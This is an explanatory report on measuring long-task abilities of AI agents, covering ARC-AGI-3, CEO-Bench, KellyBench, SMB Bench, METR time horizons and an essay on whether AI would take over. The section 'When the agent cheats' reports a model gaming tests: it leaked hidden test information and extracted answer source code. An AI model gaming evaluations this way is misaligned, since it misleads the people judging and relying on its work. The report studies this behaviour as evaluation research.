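Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with calls to the same language model, taking the majority answer from three calls for each operation. The models could then compute a correct digest without an exact calculator. When these runs failed, it was nearly always because of the main model's record-keeping. If the main model had already copied a number wrongly, correcting every arithmetic error did not fix the result.

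Far fewer runs succeeded when the harness software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, and they usually failed within the first 24 calls. Putting exactly the same text in the model's visible replies did not help, apparently because the model relied on finding its notes where they had always appeared in training. When another company hosted the same model, only two runs produced a digest, and both digests were wrong.

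This looks like the opposite of the running-sum result, in which models did well without their earlier reasoning, but the two tasks require different information. The latest total is enough to continue a sum, while the MD5 calculation also requires keeping track of the current round and where each number belongs. Deleting old text can therefore remove information the model needs as well as mistakes that would lead to more errors.

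### People as the long-term planners

In the Tower of Hanoi and MD5 experiments, people provided the overall procedure and language models carried out the steps. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect a similar division of labour to remain competitive in much larger undertakings. In the essay, which uses GPT-3 as an example of a current model, they question the idea that AI systems with long-term goals would inevitably take control from people. They think such a system should be compared with people assisted by powerful short-term AI.

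Barak and Edelman call work "short-term" if people can judge it on its own merits when it is finished. This includes work with many steps, such as writing a program to meet a specification, designing a bridge or playing a game of chess. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have a decisive advantage.

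Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the future becomes less predictable the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over several months both can do little better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence would help an engineer more than a chief executive. They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests, on which doctors averaged 7.4 and the chief executives of large companies 6.7.

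The argument about prediction is plausible, but it doesn't rule out an advantage in long-term work. A chief executive who can't foresee the next decade may still gain a great deal by noticing changes sooner and adjusting the plan faster. The Swedish figures are weaker evidence because they describe the people companies chose, not how much better a company would do under someone far more intelligent, and they cover only human levels of ability.

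Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be hard to train for, because an agent that can earn a reward only at the end will seldom get one. This is the problem from section 5, and developers have since found partial ways around it, such as rewarding incomplete solutions.

In Barak and Edelman's essay, people choose the long-term goal, divide up the work and judge the pieces. The essay doesn't claim that short-term systems could organise themselves to reach such a goal. Modern coding agents are consistent with this, even when they work for hours, because a program that meets a specification is a short-term product in the essay's sense. It is harder to say whether anyone, human or machine, can divide a long task into suitable pieces.

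### When nobody knows the steps in advance

For many long tasks, nobody can list the steps at the start. A programmer looking for the cause of an occasional crash can't know the tenth thing to try until seeing the results of the first nine. The doctors treating the woman in section 1 face the same problem. According to the essay on long tasks, METR deliberately selects such tasks. Ten short mathematics problems don't count as one long problem, and a ten-hour task should not split easily into ten one-hour tasks. The methods that solved the 20-disc puzzle therefore don't apply directly to the tasks METR uses to measure agents.

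A model could propose the steps and vote on them, but voting helps only when the right answer is the most popular one. Suppose a model chooses a good way to divide a task 40% of the time and the same bad way 60% of the time. If voting continues until one option leads by three votes, the good choice wins only 23% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. The votes may also be impossible to count. Two calls that move a disc to the same peg agree, but two good database designs may differ in every detail.

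Parts that work separately may not work together. One agent might build an online shop's payment system while another builds its refund system. Each could pass its own tests, but if the first records prices in dollars and the second in cents, a customer who returns a $20 shirt might receive 20 cents. Somebody has to test the whole shop to catch the error, or notice beforehand that both systems must use the same units.

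Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend their method to such problems. In an early version, some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication can be split up in well-known ways, and the product is easy to check, so it is far from a task such as designing a new drug. They say it is an open question whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or can be split only by methods that take too much computation to find.

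An agent can try one step, look at the result and change its plan, as a programmer does when a test fails. This works best when each result shows whether the agent is getting closer to its goal, but even people don't always get such feedback. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it, but it was far from obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

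## How do AI agents cope with environments that are unfamiliar, partly hidden or changing?

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works has to use some of its actions to find out, which researchers call *exploration*. Suppose a patient's infection has one of two equally likely causes, each cured by a different drug, and her doctors have time to try only one drug. A cure is worth 10 points, and each day of delay subtracts 1 point. Choosing a drug immediately is worth 5 points on average. A laboratory test takes a day and cures nothing, but if it is always right, testing first is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. An agent that always chose the action with the highest immediate reward would never order the test.

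The *value of information* is how much an agent gains from the better choices that the information allows. Here it is 5 points, before subtracting the point lost to the delay. If the test is right only 80% of the time, testing first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points. At 60% accuracy it is worth 5, no better than treating immediately. A second, independent 80% test would add nothing, because it could not lead the doctors to a better choice. If it agreed with the first, they would choose the same drug anyway, and if it disagreed, they would be back to even odds.

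Information also goes out of date. If there is a 25% chance that the cause switches before treatment begins, the 80%-accurate test points to the right drug only 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and testing first is worth 5.5 points. In a changing environment, an agent has to keep exploring and decide which of its old observations still apply.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test exploration. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing games, so that remembered facts would help as little as possible. They also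 checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps would not beat any level after the introductory one.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If an AI completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, roughly the median for people who completed that level, the level's score is

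min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matched the baseline on the first two levels and failed the rest would score (1 + 2)/15 = 20%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score. A model can score 0.5% by finishing some levels very inefficiently, so that score does not mean it completed one game in 200.

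When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, a score that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as verified. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

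### What earlier models got wrong

Before this rise, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The team wrote down a correct strategy for each game and asked coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it. These agents may have misjudged some runs, but many of the examples are easy to follow.

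The most common problem was that the models identified what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into a working model of the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player has to reproduce a picture with paint. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

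The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about key combinations was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a paddle and ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

Completing a level could also reinforce an agent's mistaken theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character, when the game was about pushing and matching shapes. The level was simple enough to beat anyway, but the model treated its success as confirmation, used the same theory in the second level and never recovered.

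Opus 4.7 tended to settle on wrong theories too early, whereas GPT-5.5 tended to consider more ideas but struggle to act on a good one. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 found the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### How much the harness mattered

Some of this confusion may have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

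OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary instead of just deleting them, a method called *compaction*. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests scored 48% on these games.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares its 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on private games, which are harder. Still, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted that general settings available to every customer were fair. He objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Such a harness can greatly inflate a score. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version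 of one public game, but the model still scored 0% on another.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to choose what to write in the notes that it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction when the record gets long. Astra's scores on the private games were:

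| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

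The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people took the test, because people remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

### Trial and error, or understanding?

The 160 early runs fit fairly well with the view that AI agents only act, observe and adjust, without understanding their environment. For example, the model that assumed teleporting clicks kept using an action because it had worked, without checking why.

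ARC-AGI-3's scoring helps test this view because it counts actions, and trial and error without a model of the game should take many more of them. ARC Prize expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it made up during play. In a separate test, a harness called PRO-LONG let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what actually happened. This is what section 1 called a world model, and Astra built it during the game. So the claim that agents only adjust their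 actions is wrong about Astra in these games, unless "understanding" means more than an accurate model that the agent can use to plan.

It is less clear how far this ability extends. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its earlier benchmarks. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the correct number codes for the colours, although the prompt had not included them.

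Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and its results on another test give some reason to suspect that it was trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, but his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

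Other evidence suggests that low scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflected difficulty with grids rather than with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. A Gemini model took a median of 24 steps per level, and people took 23. But the logic of the text versions wasn't exactly the same, and five games are a small sample.

ARC-AGI-3 is also easier to learn from than much of real life. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, an action always has the same result in the same state, and the player sees that result immediately. Tests that simulate a business or a betting market lack some or all of these advantages.

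### Running a company for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent can, for example, set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and negotiate with large customers. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, and can write code to analyse the data.

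Simulated customers subscribe if the product's quality is high enough for its price, but the agent can't see how much they would pay, what quality they expect or how satisfied they are. It has to estimate these from subscriptions, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Its spending often brings in revenue only weeks later. Conditions also change with the economy and in response to the agent, because a competitor copies some of the agent's improvements, which raises customers' expectations.

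Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. Only three models ever finished with more than the starting $1 million, and none did as well as a simple rule that made no use of a language model:

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 runs |
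| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 runs |

The rule keeps prices, usage limits and the quality tier of the underlying AI model fixed. It concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison with the agents is uneven because Chen and colleagues found the rule's settings by trying many combinations in the simulation and keeping the best one. The rule therefore started with information that each agent had to gather while its money was running out. Still, the result shows that a simple, profitable strategy existed and that no agent found a better one in its three runs.

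The model rankings are unreliable. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports earlier results from the same benchmark. Fable 5 reached $47.2 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, all above the rule's $15.8 million. In the later version of the paper, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,000. In both versions, only three models ended a run with more money than they started with.

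Final cash is also an odd measure of a company's success, because a real owner would probably prefer a company that still had customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier.

Even so, the better models did learn about their hidden market. Each group of customers responds best to one of five advertising channels, so an agent that chose at random would spend about 20% of its budget on the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent a larger share there, while three of the weakest models spent a smaller one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately.

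Change was an important part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Shortening the simulation to 50 days did not help any of the models they tested make a profit, which suggests that its length wasn't the main obstacle. However, a company that starts with no customers also has little time to earn back its costs in 50 days.

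### Betting on a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used real events instead of an invented market. Agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using historical results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. After each of 120 matchdays, an agent received the latest results and could revise its predictions. Patterns in football can change. Home advantage, for example, shrank when the pandemic kept crowds out of stadiums.

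An accurate prediction isn't enough to make money. The bettor's probabilities must be closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, and the size of each bet matters too. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the fraction of the bettor's money to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r,

where p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins. At even odds (r = 1), a bettor who believes p is 55% should stake 10%. If that is correct, 120 such bets in a row will typically increase the money by about 82%. If the true probability is 50%, they will typically lose about 45% of it. An error of five percentage points can therefore turn a large gain into a large loss, which is why professional bettors often stake less than the formula suggests.

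Each model played the same season five times, and every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Grady and colleagues found that the models adapted poorly and allowed too little for errors in their own estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better when given research papers on betting or a different harness.

Beating bookmakers is hard for people too, so the lack of a profit is weak evidence of poor judgement, but the size of the losses is stronger evidence. Agents had to place at least one bet per matchday but could stake as little as a penny, so an agent that realised it had no advantage could have risked only £1.20 of its £220 over the season. The best model lost the equivalent of nearly £18. All these models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, so newer ones may do better.

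### Writing down the cause without acting on it

A third simulation separates noticing a problem from acting on it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which an agent buys stock for a wholesale business for 90 days. The agent starts each morning with only its notes from earlier days. If the business runs out of a product, the records don't show how much more walk-in customers would have bought. Regular customers who don't get what they ordered may order less for several weeks. An agent that buys too little can therefore make demand look low in the records, which seems to justify buying even less.

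Researchers compared what nine models wrote with what the models bought. In 107 of 136 cases, the agent stocked less than 60% of the amount it forecast. Some caution may have been sensible, because stock ties up cash, but the agents also rarely acted on the causes they identified. In runs where customers reacted to shortages, 21.4% of the agents' records connected falling orders with earlier shortages. Only 3.7% of those runs had an agent that both recorded this connection and began protecting supplies for all its regular customers within three mornings.

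Some agents had worked out why orders were falling and recorded the reason in their notes, but they didn't change their purchases enough, which is almost the reverse of trial and error without understanding.

### What the failures share, and what simulations leave out

The agents in all three simulations had trouble changing course in response to evidence. Many CEO-Bench agents had records showing which advertising worked but still spent their money elsewhere. KellyBench agents kept betting after their results gave them reason to doubt their predictions. Similarly, in early ARC-AGI-3 runs, a model saw that an action rotated an object but did not use that fact in a plan.

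Poor memory may explain some of this. The CEO-Bench harness clears the agent's history every simulated week, except for a file the agent maintains, and Astra's results show how much a harness's memory can matter. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because even when SMB Bench agents had written the cause in their notes, they usually didn't protect supplies for all their regular customers soon afterwards. Better-known harnesses didn't fix the problem in CEO-Bench either. Fable 5 did worse with Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with Codex, apparently because both took far fewer turns per simulated day.

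Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore limited evidence about how it would run a business. It shows that an agent can discover fixed rules quickly when each action has a clear, immediate result. Chen and colleagues did not test Astra on CEO-Bench, where the effects of a bad decision may take weeks to show up and the rules for success keep changing.

The simulations are also simpler than the activities they imitate. CEO-Bench reduces a product to a single quality score and leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. KellyBench uses real match results, but an agent's bets don't move the odds, as large bets can in a real market. A simulated company can face only the kinds of surprise its designers programmed. Real work may be easier to learn from in other ways; for example, a manager can phone a customer who left and ask why.

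## How long a task can current systems complete?

On METR's software tasks, the time horizon of the best AI agents rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. Since then, the strongest models have become too capable for those tasks to measure well. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

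### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so old models score close to zero and new ones soon score close to 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to place models of very different ability on one scale that is meaningful in human terms.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. One contains 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR's scale therefore runs from single-step prediction to long sequences of dependent actions.

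METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people who attempt it.
2. Run the agent on the same tasks and record which ones it completes.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

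If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from eight hours to 16.

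eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the result refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent runs continuously. It is easy to misread as the time an agent can work without help. An agent might finish in 40 minutes a task that takes a person 12 hours, or run for two days and fail a task that takes a person 20 minutes.

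METR chose length as its measure partly because agents often seemed to have the skills for individual steps but struggled to string them together (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Length is only a proxy for difficulty, so a longer horizon doesn't show which abilities improved.

### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives much of the series in rounded figures. The table adds METR's results for two models from November 2025 and for Claude Mythos Preview:

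| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Upper end above 20 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | – |
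| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because METR changed its tasks and calculations. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks and ran on new evaluation software. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR attributed most such changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software.

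METR then revised its statistical method in March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The change in method alone lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

These corrections are small compared with the roughly 180-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but they matter more when comparing models released a few months apart. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes both the 6-hour estimate for GPT-5.2 and the 16-hour bound for Mythos Preview. Lee quotes David Rein of METR stressing how noisy these estimates are.

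### How quickly the horizon is growing

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Its Time Horizon 1.1 update gave shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

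The choice makes a large difference to any forecast. If a model had a 12-hour horizon today, these rates would lead to very different horizons a year later:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Newsroom America | 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours |
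| *METR Time Horizons* | 110 days | 10 times | 120 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

The slowest rate leads to a horizon of about one working week, and the fastest to about five weeks. Measuring the rate over a longer period averages over more models but may hide a real change of pace. A shorter period picks up the change but depends heavily on the latest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

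The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on one model's result. The increase from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or roughly one every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were five hours, the doubling time would be 4.8 months, and if it were 66 hours, it would be 2.1 months. METR fits its trends to many models instead of two, which reduces the effect of an error in any one model but doesn't remove it.

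Epoch AI provides some independent evidence that progress sped up. It found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The acceleration therefore looks real for the kinds of work that developers trained models on most directly, but it may not extend much further.

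*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the length of tasks AI systems can complete would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' computing budgets that they can no longer expand it as quickly.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's results, which *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* discusses. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, in the way that a radioactive material decays:

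P(success) = 0.5ᵗᐟʰ.

If an agent's success rate has a half-life h, it completes a task of length t with probability P = 0.5^(t/h), so h is its 50% time horizon. This is the pⁿ formula from section 3 with minutes in place of steps. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's data.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 1 hour 33 minutes. METR measured only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 0.09 instead of 0.32. A logistic curve through both measured points has a β of about 0.58, and it differs from Ord's curve at both ends:

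| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and apparently more reliable on long ones. Part of the gap may be noise, since the 50% figure was very uncertain. But under Ord's model, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 84 minutes, less than a third of METR's estimate. Opus 4.6 also departs from the model. METR's first figures for it were 1 hour 3 minutes at 80% and 14 hours 30 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.07.

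Mixed difficulty could explain the mismatch even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and a half-life of ten hours on the other 70%. Its success rate would be 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches both measurements for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would fit these two numbers just as well, so the match doesn't prove that METR's tasks divide this way.

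The same mixture would also explain why METR's agents appear to fail less often as a task goes on, a finding from the essay on long tasks discussed in section 7. In this example, the average failure rate drops from about 1.1% per minute at the start to about 0.14% per minute after two hours, because by then the agent has already failed nearly all the tasks it is bad at.

The essay also warns against treating human time as proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. A person may need an hour to read a file that a model reads in one step, but only a minute to find a button that takes an agent 30 attempts. Ord's idea probably explains part of why long tasks are harder, but a single half-life describes a whole model poorly.

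The two curves differ most at high reliability. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about four minutes. On the logistic curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that METR's graph has no data for 95% or 99% success and argues that 50% success is not evidence of reliable performance.

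A 16-hour horizon at 50% success doesn't justify leaving an agent alone with 16-hour jobs. But a few faulty tasks hardly change the 50% horizon, while they can make higher success rates impossible to measure. If 2% of the tasks had broken tests that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. To measure that level of reliability, METR would need many more tasks, with very few faults.

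### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's February progress report (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, METR had little evidence about the model's limit.

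Time Horizon 1.1 increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For an agent that completes half of these long tasks, the increase reduces the standard error of its success rate from about 13 percentage points to 9, assuming the tasks are independent. There are even fewer tasks at the longest durations, though, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite.

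The human times are uncertain too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based them on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If these people took twice as long on every task as typical experts would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because experts are hardest to recruit for long tasks.

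A model's horizon also depends on the harness it runs in. METR has used a simple one called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A developer's own harness might give the model better memory or more ways to check its work, and section 8 showed how much that can raise a score. Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably came from such additions rather than from larger models. The distinction matters more for forecasting the effect of building larger models than for judging what a complete system can do.

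### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

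Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not a reliable range for the suite |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of human work. None of the three ways of handling cheating gives a fair measure of ability. Counting it as failure probably understates ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Finding an answer key can be much easier than doing the work, so counting cheating as success overstates ability. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

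METR therefore treated none of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since a programmer who asked for working software and got a trick to pass the tests would call the job a failure. But METR notes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect how much a model cheats, so a change in instructions could move the measured horizon without any change in skill.

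### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses the shortage of difficult tasks by adding some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

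Estimating how long a task takes is less reliable than timing someone who does it, but timing becomes expensive as tasks get longer. At $150 an hour, paying three experts to attempt each of 30 hundred-hour tasks would cost $1.35 million. If METR's estimates were twice the true lengths, the resulting horizons would also be twice as long as they should be, an error equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. The extra tasks can therefore show that models are still improving, but not exactly how long a task they can complete.

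The original tasks all had automatic scoring, which rules out much of the work whose quality people disagree about. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth adopting. That finding is also hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals from human researchers the same judges would reject, because most first ideas for an experiment may be poor.

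The gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement fits section 5's account of training, because reinforcement learning gets less usable feedback when results are slow or hard to check. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

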